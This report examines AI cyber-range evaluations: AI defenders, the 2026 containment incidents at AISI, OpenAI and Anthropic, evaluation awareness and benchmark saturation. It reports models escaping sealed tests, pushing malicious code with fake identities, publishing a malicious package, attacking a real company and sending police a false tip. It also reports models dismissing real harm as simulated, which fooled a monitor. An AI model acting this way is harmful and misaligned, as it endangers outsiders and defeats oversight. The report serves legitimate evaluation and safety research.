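| alias2-mini | 11 machines compromised in 4 hours 45 minutes | No machines compromised in 4 hours 39 minutes |

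At the technology company, alias2-mini detected the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Opus 4.6. The paper calls this ten times faster, but its figures give a factor of six. Even so, the attacker compromised as many machines as it did when there was no defender. The smaller model changed none of the company's passwords and left the monitoring system on its factory settings. In the fourth hour it changed the login settings on its own machine and locked itself out.

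Opus 4.6 did better as a defender but made a similar mistake. It changed the company's passwords but left the default ones on the monitoring tools. The attacker got into those tools and found a new administrator password in the record of the defender's commands. Adding monitoring to a range can therefore give the attacker another target, as it can in a real company.

On the other range, the attacker never broke in while alias2-mini was defending, but mainly because strong passwords and other existing protections kept it out. alias2-mini put firewall rules on its own machine instead of the ones under attack, watched the wrong part of the network and never detected the attacker. Opus 4.6 detected the attack in 32 minutes and contained it 16 minutes later. An evaluator looking only at the final scores would have rated the two defenders equal.

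Some of the comparisons also make the defenders look more effective than they were. On the two-organisation range, the attacker had about 48 hours without opposition but less than seven hours against either defender. One unopposed session of 4 hours 10 minutes is a fairer comparison for the two defended sessions. The attacker compromised only three machines in that session, so the drop to zero is much smaller. However, the researchers ended the defended sessions because the attacker had stopped making progress, so more time might not have helped.

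On the technology company's network, the researchers compared Opus 4.6's result with the better of two unopposed sessions. In the other unopposed session, the attacker compromised six machines, the same number as against Opus 4.6, although crashes on some machines held it back. With only one defended session per model, it's impossible to tell how much of the difference was due to chance. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that a defender's behaviour varies and that single runs aren't enough.

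Their headline claim is that defenders reduced the attacker's success to between 0% and 55%. The 55% figure appears to come from the technology company, where it corresponds to six of 11 machines. That range leaves out less successful defences. On the 6-machine network, the attacker still captured 67% of the strings when one machine had a defender, and alias2-mini made no difference at the technology company.

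Every author of the paper is affiliated with either CYBER RANGES, which supplied two of the ranges, or Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini. Both companies could profit if evaluators decided they needed AI defenders. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* uses the experiments to promote the company's technology as "a military-grade asset". The company does tell potential customers about a defender that left default settings unchanged, and the paper describes alias2-mini's failures in detail. Still, the paper's conclusion that smaller models can be competent defenders is generous, given what happened at the technology company. The researchers blame instructions they wrote for Opus 4.6 and didn't adapt for the smaller model. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

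### Would AI defenders keep a range difficult?

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that an ordinary range becomes too easy because it stays the same while attackers improve. They say that if an AI model defends the range, better models will strengthen both attack and defense, so the test will stay difficult without a redesign.

The paper's experiments don't test this. The attacker was always Opus 4.6, and the paper includes no contest between two copies of an older model. A direct test would pit each of several generations of models against itself on the same range and check whether the attacker's success rate stayed roughly level. The paper cites some indirect support from an earlier study of contests in which AI teams both attacked and defended. That study found no statistically significant difference between the teams' performance in the two roles, but that doesn't show that the roles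 will improve at the same rate.

A defender can also make a test too hard. If no attacker captures anything, the test can't distinguish strong attackers from weak ones, just as it can't when every attacker completes it. The best defences on both MHBench networks had this effect immediately. An evaluator would still have to redesign the test by weakening the defender or giving it less time to prepare.

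Updating the defender also makes progress harder to measure. Suppose an attacker succeeds in 40% of attempts this year, and next year a newer attacker succeeds in 40% against a newer defender. The score would be the same even though both had improved, and a company that hadn't updated its defences would be in more danger than before. To measure that danger, the evaluator has to keep an old defender unchanged, but attackers will eventually learn to beat it.

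AI defenders are still useful, even if they don't keep a test difficult for ever, because they let an evaluator on a small budget see how a model reacts when someone changes the passwords or blocks its connection. Central control on the small MHBench network cost $2.81 an hour. At that rate, a defender would cost about $43 for the length of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, a small fraction of what a human would cost. This is a rough estimate, since a larger network or a newer model could cost more. The attacker and defender also need separate machines. In one experiment they shared a computer, and the attacker read the defender's instructions, which contained administrators' passwords.

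### Whether undefended ranges exaggerate the danger

One objection to AISI's results is that an attack looks more dangerous than it is when nobody tries to stop it. AISI partly accepted this in April, when it said it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the NCSC, who similarly cautioned that the Zero Energy results aren't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

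However, AISI's tests also restrict the models. In May, AISI said its token limit and simple scaffold artificially lowered success rates on its suite of short tasks. It allowed up to 100 million tokens on its ranges, and thought performance there would probably improve with more.

Sol failed on Zero Energy even though nobody was defending the network, which makes its failure more reassuring, but a larger budget or a better scaffold might have changed that result. The Astra models succeeded in every completed run, so the missing defenders are a bigger source of doubt about their results than the token budget. More tokens couldn't have raised their success rate on this range, but might help them with harder targets. Irregular reports that neither GPT-6 Astra nor Sol solved any of the "Elite" challenges in its tests on real software and hardware.

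The Dynamic Cyber Ranges experiments suggest that defenders can stop an attack or slow it greatly, but the real effect may be smaller. Although told to be stealthy, the attacker made thousands of failed login attempts and set off many alarms. The researchers acknowledge that a quieter attacker would have been harder to detect. Opus 4.6 is also much weaker than the models that solved Zero Energy.

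Real security teams don't always notice an attack. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes exercises in which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency took over the central account systems of two organisations. Only one organisation's security team detected and contained the initial break-in. Two cases are too few to show how often teams fail, but an AI defender that studies every alert within seconds would be an unrealistic stand-in for some teams.

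AI agents have also attacked at least one real network. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite ARTEMIS, a team of agents that tested the security of a university network with 8,000 machines and outperformed nine of ten human participants. A live network has the users and clutter that ranges lack, but an evaluator can't reset it between runs or safely let a model act without restrictions.

The missing defenders make less difference for badly protected organisations. Haigh pointed out that the Zero Energy network may be more secure than many live ones. He also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some UK company networks on their own. That seems a reasonable reading, because many companies have no staff watching at night and some are months behind on updates. There is much weaker evidence that the models could break into a company with a good security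 team on duty all the time.

AISI plans to separate outside and inside starts and strengthen the isolation between parts of Zero Energy. Those changes would fix the starting position but wouldn't measure a defender's effect. To measure that, AISI could run the same model with and without a fixed AI defender while simulated staff kept using the network. If each defended run cost as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run plus $43 for the defender, 12 runs would cost about $2,500.

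## Internet access, containment and models that recognise a test

Zero Energy had no internet connection, although a real intruder would have one. Connecting a test to the internet removes this handicap, but it also lets a model told to break into something reach people and companies outside the test. In 2026, AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI all disclosed that this had happened in their tests.

### AISI's incident of July 2026

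In July, AISI tested seven models in 122 runs to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. The developers' cyber filters were switched off, and the agents had internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

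In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. The agent also tried to persuade other people to run harmful code. AISI found no real-world harm but acknowledged that some attempts failed narrowly, because a person was alert rather than because of a technical barrier.

One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. The runs were therefore not independent, so "one in five" is a poor estimate of how often a fresh run would go wrong. RAND had a similar problem when one model used another's progress on a target. Resetting the range wouldn't have solved AISI's problem, because what the agent left behind was on a public website.

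The agents began acting out of scope on 25 July. AISI found out on 28 July, when its security team saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. They might have stopped them days earlier if AISI had monitored the test itself rather than relying on general security monitoring alone.

AISI gave several reasons for what happened. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models and hadn't reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, since such instructions had seemed unnecessary for models with safety training. In some runs, a mistake in the task prompt also made the agent think it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the challenge. That mistake can't explain every case, since some agents misbehaved even with the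 instructions they needed.

AISI staff will have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default, and the ranges will get the finer network controls that AISI already used in its other evaluations. New monitors will be able to flag or block actions during a run. AISI will also design tests on the assumption that a model may exceed its remit, and check that each task can be solved by the intended route.

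### The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

A week before AISI's discovery, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test through a previously unknown software flaw. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models also got into four other services.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents found in that search. In August, Anthropic discovered a fourth, which had occurred in January. All four occurred in capture-the-flag tasks from Irregular. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but the connection was open because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other. In one task, Claude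 Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and it used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target.

AISI took up to three days to notice its incident, and Anthropic took about seven months to find the one from January. The two victims Anthropic had contacted by 30 July hadn't noticed anything, so an evaluator who waits for an outside complaint may never learn that a test has leaked.

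Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers milder cases, such as submitting forms on real websites and working around restrictions on data. Many of these were unrelated to hacking tests. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes one in which Claude Haiku 4.5, while doing example tasks on random web pages, sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a murder. Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months later.

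Anthropic then cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. It also dropped some public evaluations or moved them offline, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

OpenAI had a second escape on 20 September, when a research model reached the internet through a misconfigured server. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and resumed training on 1 October. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI considers live access unnecessary for training and "most evaluation", which implies that some evaluations still need it.

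### What a sealed test loses

Without the internet, a model can't look up a newly published flaw, fetch a missing tool or rent a server to attack from. If it fails, the evaluator can't tell whether an attacker with internet access would have failed too. A sealed test also leaves out the cloud services that most companies depend on, unless someone builds imitations of them. Evaluators who drop a public benchmark because it needs live websites can no longer compare their models with other people's results on it.

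Sealing does help accuracy in one way, by preventing a model from finding a published solution to the task online. None of these organisations has reported running the same range with and without internet access, so the size of the overall effect is unknown.

### Partial remedies and their costs

Filtered access lets a model fetch approved software and nothing else. OpenAI was already using it in July. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) explains that OpenAI's models could reach the internet only through an internal store of software packages, and that they escaped through that store. A filter is a program connected to both the test environment and the internet, so a sufficiently good hacker can attack it.

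OpenAI later removed many of its remaining connections but kept some for logging and for checking identities. It then had its own AI agents attack them. The agents found weaknesses in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that the exercise used hundreds of billions of tokens. At the price per token of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, 100 billion tokens would cost about $230,000.

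A small evaluator can't pay for that, but OpenAI contributed the resulting fixes to several open-source programs that isolate software, and anyone who keeps those programs up to date gets the fixes free.

Local copies are safer than a filter because the model never needs a live connection. OpenAI built an "offline world" of stored web pages for this purpose. A team with less money could copy only the software packages and manuals that an attacker would probably want. But the copies go out of date and contain only what someone expected the model to need. A model with an unexpected plan might fail because it lacks a tool that a real attacker could download in a minute.

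Physically disconnecting the computers would be the most thorough solution. In *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler says that research teams would then have to work at data centres around the world, and he questions whether the extra security would justify the cost. Most outside evaluators couldn't disconnect anyway, because the model runs on the developer's computers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) therefore allows its testing partners one outside connection, to the model itself, and tells them to keep the access keys out of the model's reach.

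Live monitoring seems affordable by comparison. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing used by the run it monitors, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). At that rate, monitoring would add about $34 to the $168 cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run. But OpenAI's monitor reads the model's internal activity. Outside evaluators usually can't see that activity, so they would need a monitor that reads the model's text and actions instead.

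Someone also has to respond to the alerts. OpenAI expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes. A small team can't easily respond that quickly throughout a run of 15 hours or more, so it would do better to have the monitor end the run automatically. A false alarm would then waste a run, but that costs fairly little.

Monitors can also be wrong, as Anthropic found when it tested several on the transcripts of its incidents. A new monitor that blocks escape attempts caught these attempts reliably. Another, which reviews transcripts after a run, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning repeatedly described everything as simulated and the monitor treated this as true. It flagged about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results.

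Removing the reasoning doesn't always help. In a different incident, the same monitor would probably have flagged nothing if the model hadn't written that it was causing harm. An evaluator could run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and investigate anything that either run flags.

The cheapest precautions are careful prompt wording and checks before testing. Anthropic asks its partners to state which targets and actions are allowed, and to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The second wording becomes false if someone misconfigures the network, and it gives the model a reason to think any website it reaches is fake. Partners should also confirm the task is solvable. Before testing, they should have the model try to escape from the test environment under close supervision, with no internet connection.

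But instructions are a weak safeguard in a long run. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. The original run lasted more than 1,800 actions, so a reminder at the beginning would probably have had little effect by the end. An evaluator could repeat the reminder throughout the run, although Anthropic didn't test this.

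### How models recognise a test

A simulated company usually has an invented name and a short history. Its employees may write like a language model, because one wrote their messages. Details like these can produce evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave differently. Anthropic suspects that training adds to the problem. Many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may have learned to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

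Some of the precautions above probably make it easier for a model to recognise a test. A stored copy of the web has no new pages, and a list of permitted targets reveals that the task is an exercise.

It matters less if a model recognises a capability evaluation, because it may try just as hard, although it may also guess that the designer has planted a solution. Recognition is a bigger problem in a safeguard test, where the model might refuse a tester's request that it would have granted to a real criminal. An evaluator with little money could therefore tell the model about the exercise in capability evaluations and pay for a convincing disguise only in tests of how it behaves.

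One cheap way to measure evaluation awareness is to search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test, but models don't write down everything that affects their behaviour. Researchers can also pause a run and ask the model what it thinks is happening, though its answers depend on how they ask. Mythos 5 acknowledged in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question that it might be causing real harm, and in 27% when researchers described the question as private.

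A more informative method is to change the evidence the model sees about whether it is being tested, then rerun the next few steps. If the model behaves differently when its surroundings look real, its belief about being tested affects its behaviour. Anthropic also used tools that try to translate a model's internal activity into words, but these need access that few outsiders have, and they sometimes produce wrong explanations.

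### What the measurements found in 2026

Bengio and colleagues warned in February that tests could give false reassurance if models recognise them. Anthropic's results suggest that recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic built a simulated hacking task whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. An AI auditor simulated the rest of the world. The researchers counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into someone else's system.

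| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% |

In every harmful run that Anthropic reviewed, the model's reasoning treated the situation as at least partly fake. Mythos 5's reasoning usually described the whole environment as simulated. In about a quarter of its harmful runs, it treated the computers as real but the people as bots or actors.

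The models were right that the environment was a simulation, which makes the percentages hard to interpret. They may be too high, because a model might never do these things to a target it considered real, and because the auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. But the percentages for the newer models could be too low if those models sometimes recognised the test without saying so and behaved well because of it. Anthropic is cautious about using the exact figures to rank its models.

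### When a model takes a real system for a simulation

The incidents at Anthropic show that a model can mistake a real system for a simulation. It is therefore unsafe to assume that models misbehave only in simulations, where nobody gets hurt.

Before publishing its malicious package, Mythos 5 wrote that doing so on the real internet would be a real attack and not acceptable. It then dismissed this concern. It didn't recognise the organisations that vouched for the websites' security, and it took the date, 2026, as a sign that the scene was staged, but the organisations and the date were both real.

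Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could tell a real system from a simulated one. It showed separate copies of the model the result of each action, one at a time and without the rest of the run. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system, while the model had clearly done so for only 1% in the original run. Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, but during the original run it had already committed to a plan that depended on the internet being fake.

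The model's stated belief may not have driven its behaviour. Researchers replayed the moment before it committed to publishing the package and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, much as before. It stopped using the original route only when it was told outright in a message that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of those replays.

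Anyone who measures evaluation awareness by counting remarks such as "this is a simulation" could therefore mistake a model's excuse for what it believes. Anthropic made a similar error in July, when it accepted what the models had written about their surroundings and called the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (the models' tendency to behave as intended). In September it said it should have avoided such strong claims, and described the models' reasoning as biased and their behaviour as reckless.

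An unreleased research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and decided that it was looking at a complete replica. It later realised its mistake and stopped attacking. In July, Anthropic cautiously suggested, based on this behaviour, that more advanced models might respond better. But when researchers reran the model from the point where it had stopped, it stopped again in only about 5% of attempts. The original decision to stop was probably luck, which nobody could have known from a single run.

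Recognising that a system is real may not stop a model from attacking it. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often in replays with clues that the attack was unauthorised. A list of permitted targets might have been more useful for that model than making the simulation more or less convincing.

These findings come from a few incidents, and Anthropic investigated its own models, mostly using other models as judges. It has agreed to give METR, an independent AI evaluator, at least eight weeks to investigate, with access to transcripts and staff. AISI also plans a METR review. It still can't say when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and it describes the evidence so far as mixed.

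## How tests lose their difficulty

Even a well-sealed, convincing test becomes less useful as it ages. Scores can rise because models get better at the skill it measures, because its answers leak, or because developers tune their systems to do well on it, and you can't tell from the score alone which of these is responsible. The test also becomes less realistic as companies replace the software and defences it imitates, which may not change the score at all.

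### Leaks, tuning and outdated targets

A test is contaminated when its items or their solutions are in a model's training data, or when the model can reach them during the test. Security puzzles are especially prone to this because players often publish their solutions after a competition. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) assembles a large collection of security tests and takes many of its puzzles from public code repositories. In the Dynamic Cyber Ranges experiments, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues saw agents retrieve published solutions. Sealing a test prevents such lookups but doesn't remove answers the model learned in training.

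Alias Robotics has been unusually open about tuning its hacking agent. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano et al., 2025) describes entering the agent in five competitions. After one of them, the team concluded that the agent needed to run for 48 hours to finish near the top, so they rebuilt it to last that long and won the next contest. That change would also help in a real attack, where persistence matters. Some of the agent's other successes would transfer less well. For example, it solved one 400-point puzzle in under seven minutes by extracting the readable text from a program and searching for the word "flag", a label that real companies don't put on their secrets.

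Developers can tune for safeguard tests too. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks using results from up to 192 models. Models that did well on two tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a test of answering harmless requests that look harmful, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A developer could therefore raise a refusal score by making a model refuse more requests of every kind, although the correlations don't show that anyone did this on purpose.

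A test can also go out of date while models still find it hard. One of CAIBench's ten cyber ranges relies on Shellshock, a flaw that became public in 2014. Exploiting it shows that a model can attack a machine nobody has updated for more than a decade, but a model that fails might still be able to break into a modern company's network with a newer method.

### How much an item still tells testers

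Item response theory, which grew out of human exams, offers a way to calculate how useful a test item still is. In its simplest form, a model of ability *c* attempts an item of difficulty θ (theta), and its probability of success is:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(*c* − θ)))

Ability and difficulty are on the same scale. When they are equal, the model succeeds half the time. (Many papers, including the one by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, use θ for ability instead.)

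The item's information measures how much one attempt narrows down the estimate of the model's ability. For a pass-or-fail result, it equals the squared slope of P divided by P(1 − P). In this statistical model the slope is P(1 − P), so the information is also P(1 − P).

| How far the model's ability exceeds the item's difficulty | Chance of success | Information | Items needed to match one well-matched item |
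|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 38 |

A test's information is the sum of its items' information, as *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) explains. Forty items that are all 3 units too easy give 40 × 0.045, or about 1.8. Seven well-matched items give 7 × 0.25, or 1.75. An evaluator who pays to run the 40 easy items therefore learns about as much as from seven well-matched ones. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the information, so it is about 0.74 with the 40 easy items and 0.32 with 40 well-matched ones.

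An item that is 3 units too hard is just as uninformative. At a 2025 contest in hacking industrial systems, the Alias Robotics agent solved 32 of 34 challenges. No team solved one of the two it missed, so that challenge couldn't distinguish between teams. The other was worth 1,000 points and apparently accounted for the whole gap between the agent and three human teams that finished exactly 1,000 points ahead, though the agent had stopped halfway through the contest.

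The simple formula assumes that all items are equally good at separating strong models from weak ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this assumption and rejected it for all eight of their benchmarks. Within each benchmark, the items' discrimination (*a*), or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability, varied about tenfold. When discrimination is included, P depends on *a*(*c* − θ) and the information becomes *a*²P(1 − P). Doubling *a* from 1 to 2 raises an item's maximum information from 0.25 to 1. But for a model 3 units above the item, the information is 99% below its maximum when *a* is 2, compared with 82% when *a* is 1.

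The most useful items can therefore suddenly become too easy. AISI's hardened range, Zero Energy, resembled a very sharp item because GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved it in every completed run.

A few items that distinguish well between models can also supply most of a benchmark's information. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) found this pattern in three of the six benchmarks it studied. Testers may therefore learn much less from a test than its number of items suggests.

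Adding up information also requires the items to be independent, meaning that for a model of given ability, passing one doesn't make passing another more likely. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) warns that this assumption can fail for AI benchmarks. For example, *Cybench* (2024), a widely used set of 40 security puzzles, includes puzzles called "noisy_crc" and "noisier_crc". A model that can solve one probably has a head start on the other, so testers learn less from the pair than they would from two unrelated puzzles.

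Testers also have to estimate difficulty from earlier models' results. If every model passes an item, the results fit any sufficiently low difficulty, so testers can't tell whether the item is 3 units too easy or 6. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) found that the estimated information of many items fell to almost zero at the extremes of ability. Allowing for uncertainty about difficulty could also change which items looked most useful. The estimates are therefore least reliable for the strongest models, which evaluators usually care about most.

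### Esposito and Zhang's model of a wearing-out test

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, add leaks and costs to this picture. They give an item's value as:

φ(θ − *c*)(1 − *z*)

Here *c* is the ability of the best current models. The function φ (phi) is highest when an item's difficulty equals that ability, and it falls as the item gets easier or harder. The exposure *z* runs from 0 to 1 and covers both leaked answers and tuning for the test. One function with the right shape for φ is P(1 − P). With it, a perfectly matched item with an exposure of 0.8 has a value of 0.25 × 0.2, or 0.05, about the same as an unexposed item that is 3 units too easy.

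Esposito and Zhang weight these values by importance and add them up to get the benchmark's validity, *B*. The variance of the random error in a model's score is proportional to 1/*B*², so halving the validity quadruples it. They also assume that the cost of writing an item rises ever faster with its difficulty, because few experts can write problems that challenge the best models.

Some of the paper's conclusions follow from these assumptions. If φ has a single peak at zero, items that are already too easy must lose value as AI models improve, and the remaining value must be concentrated near the best models' ability. If harder items cost more, replacing stale items with well-matched ones must also become more expensive. The single peak and the accelerating cost are assumed, so the mathematical model isn't evidence for either. Item response theory independently supports the peak, but the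 claim about costs needs data.

The formula also implies that progress initially makes a fixed test more informative if the test is much too hard when it is new. This lasts until models catch up with it. In the formula, a leak can reduce an item's value only to zero, but a leaked item can mislead testers if one model has seen the answer and its rival hasn't. Esposito and Zhang put this error into a separate bias term, and adding more items from the same leaked source wouldn't remove it.

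The labour data come from micro1, a company that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation. They cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance, who typically earned more per hour on the platform than in their main jobs. This premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. That supports the idea that difficult work costs more, but it doesn't show how much a test item of a given difficulty costs, or whether that cost accelerates as models improve. None of the four fields is computer security, and micro1 benefits commercially if AI developers believe that top experts are scarce.

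### How quickly tests have decayed

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that success rates on security puzzles rose from 6% to over 75% within twenty months. They cite CAIBench for these figures, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 75% of a basic set of puzzles but only 46% of Cybench. The 75% therefore probably comes from fairly easy puzzles.

When Cybench, a set of cybersecurity puzzles, appeared in 2024, models working without hints solved only puzzles that had taken human teams up to 11 minutes. The hardest had taken a human team almost 25 hours. AI World's *Cybench, a yardstick AI outgrew* (2026) puts GPT-4o's score at 12.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 93% in early 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview then solved every puzzle on the first attempt. The test set-ups differed, so these results don't form a precise trend, but those differences are unlikely to explain a rise this large.

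CyberGym, a much larger test with 1,507 tasks based on vulnerabilities in real software, lost its difficulty even faster. depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* reports that the best single model scored 17.9% when the test launched in June 2025, and that Mythos scored 83.1% in April 2026. Several companies now report more than 90%. Adding tasks helps testers measure small differences between models, but it doesn't make each task harder.

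In December 2025, Alias Robotics went further and declared such puzzle contests "a solved game for well-engineered AI agents". But in one contest, its own agent left 27% of the challenges unsolved after 24 hours. The company also sells the technology it was praising. Later results have made the claim more plausible, at least for established puzzle sets like Cybench.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked beyond security and found signs of saturation in 29 of 60 text benchmarks. They took the gap between the best and fifth-best scores and divided it by the uncertainty in that gap to get a ratio, *R*. Then they calculated:

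saturation index = exp(−*R*²)

A benchmark scores close to 1 when the top models' results are too similar to tell apart. The 29 benchmarks scored at least 0.7, and 14 scored at least 0.9.

The count of 29, and so the figure of "nearly half", is rough because it depends heavily on how the researchers estimated uncertainty. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they used the square root of the number of items. Suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 93% on a benchmark with 1,600 items. Treating these as 40 items gives a high index of 0.87, while using all 1,600 gives a very low one of 0.003. When Akhtar and colleagues varied this setting, only about a fifth of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five, although their ranking changed much less.

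The index can also be high when all the top scores are low. Akhtar and colleagues call this "stagnation" and distinguish it in principle from saturation, which requires scores near the ceiling. But they use the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so their count of saturated benchmarks may include some that models are still far from mastering.

Older benchmarks were more often saturated (55% of those over five years old, compared with 43% of those under two), but the trend was not statistically significant. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years.

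Akhtar and colleagues also found no clear advantage for benchmarks with private items, but only four of the 60 were private, which is too few to show that secrecy is useless. Still, secrecy probably has a limited effect, because it can prevent leaks but can't stop models from improving.

### AISI's narrow cyber suite

AISI's narrow cyber suite shows how running out of difficult items affects a test's trend. The suite consists of self-contained tasks, such as reverse-engineering a program or exploiting a website. AISI measures their difficulty by how long a human expert would need. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

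AISI uses these times to calculate a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model can complete with a chosen reliability. At 80% reliability, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes, meaning it would succeed four times out of five on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty for AI, because models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, and they easily complete others that people find hard.

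In November 2025, AISI estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. The horizon would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the slower rate and 5.9-fold at the faster one. Sparse data may explain some of the change, because the earlier estimate rested on even fewer models than the later one. The later estimate was fairly stable, though, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out.

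Other estimates are close to the faster rate. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from software engineering tests by METR, an independent evaluator. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* had earlier estimated about 5 months from five cyber benchmarks, when the best models had a 50% chance of completing a six-minute task.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both of AISI's trends. At one doubling every 4.7 months, a horizon of 16 minutes would take about 26 months to reach 12 hours, the length of the longest task in the suite. Within about eight months of Sonnet 4.5's release, Mythos Preview was completing that task on every attempt. This shows how quickly the suite was running out of tasks hard enough to challenge new models, although success on one long task doesn't establish a 12-hour horizon.

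Only six tasks were estimated to take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI had few human timings for them. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. A model's horizon is the task length at which its success rate drops to 80%. If a model still succeeds almost every time at 12 hours, researchers can't tell from this suite whether the drop comes at 13 hours or 13 weeks.

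AISI got these results while limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without the cap, GPT-5.5 also completed the sixth long task every time, and overall success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate time horizons. In terms of item response theory, the cap makes the tasks harder, bringing their difficulty back towards the models' ability. It also lets AISI compare new models with old ones.

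But a real attacker doesn't have to stop at 2.5 million tokens. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer of the two Astra models, used about 29 times as many in its median run. Under the cap, a model could also get a longer horizon by using fewer tokens for the same work, without being able to do anything new. AISI's horizons are therefore better for tracking progress than for estimating what an attacker could do with a model.

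### Why a perfect score sets no upper limit

A saturated test can still show that a model has a capability. If a model completes a task without having seen the solution, it can do that task, regardless of how many other models can too. That may be all an evaluator needs to know when a decision depends on one specific ability, such as exploiting a certain kind of flaw. Contamination weakens even this conclusion, because the model may only be repeating an answer.

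A saturated test can't show how capable a model is. Suppose a model passes 40 independent items of equal difficulty. A model whose ability is 3 units above that difficulty would have about a 14% chance of passing them all. At 6 units above, the chance would be 91%, and at 10 units, almost 100%. The perfect score is good evidence that the model is at least 2.6 units above the items, but it is consistent with any higher ability.

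Evaluators can set an upper limit on a model's capability only if they see the model fail despite thorough elicitation. A saturated test produces almost no failures, which is a serious problem for a developer who wants to argue that a model is too weak to need strong protections.

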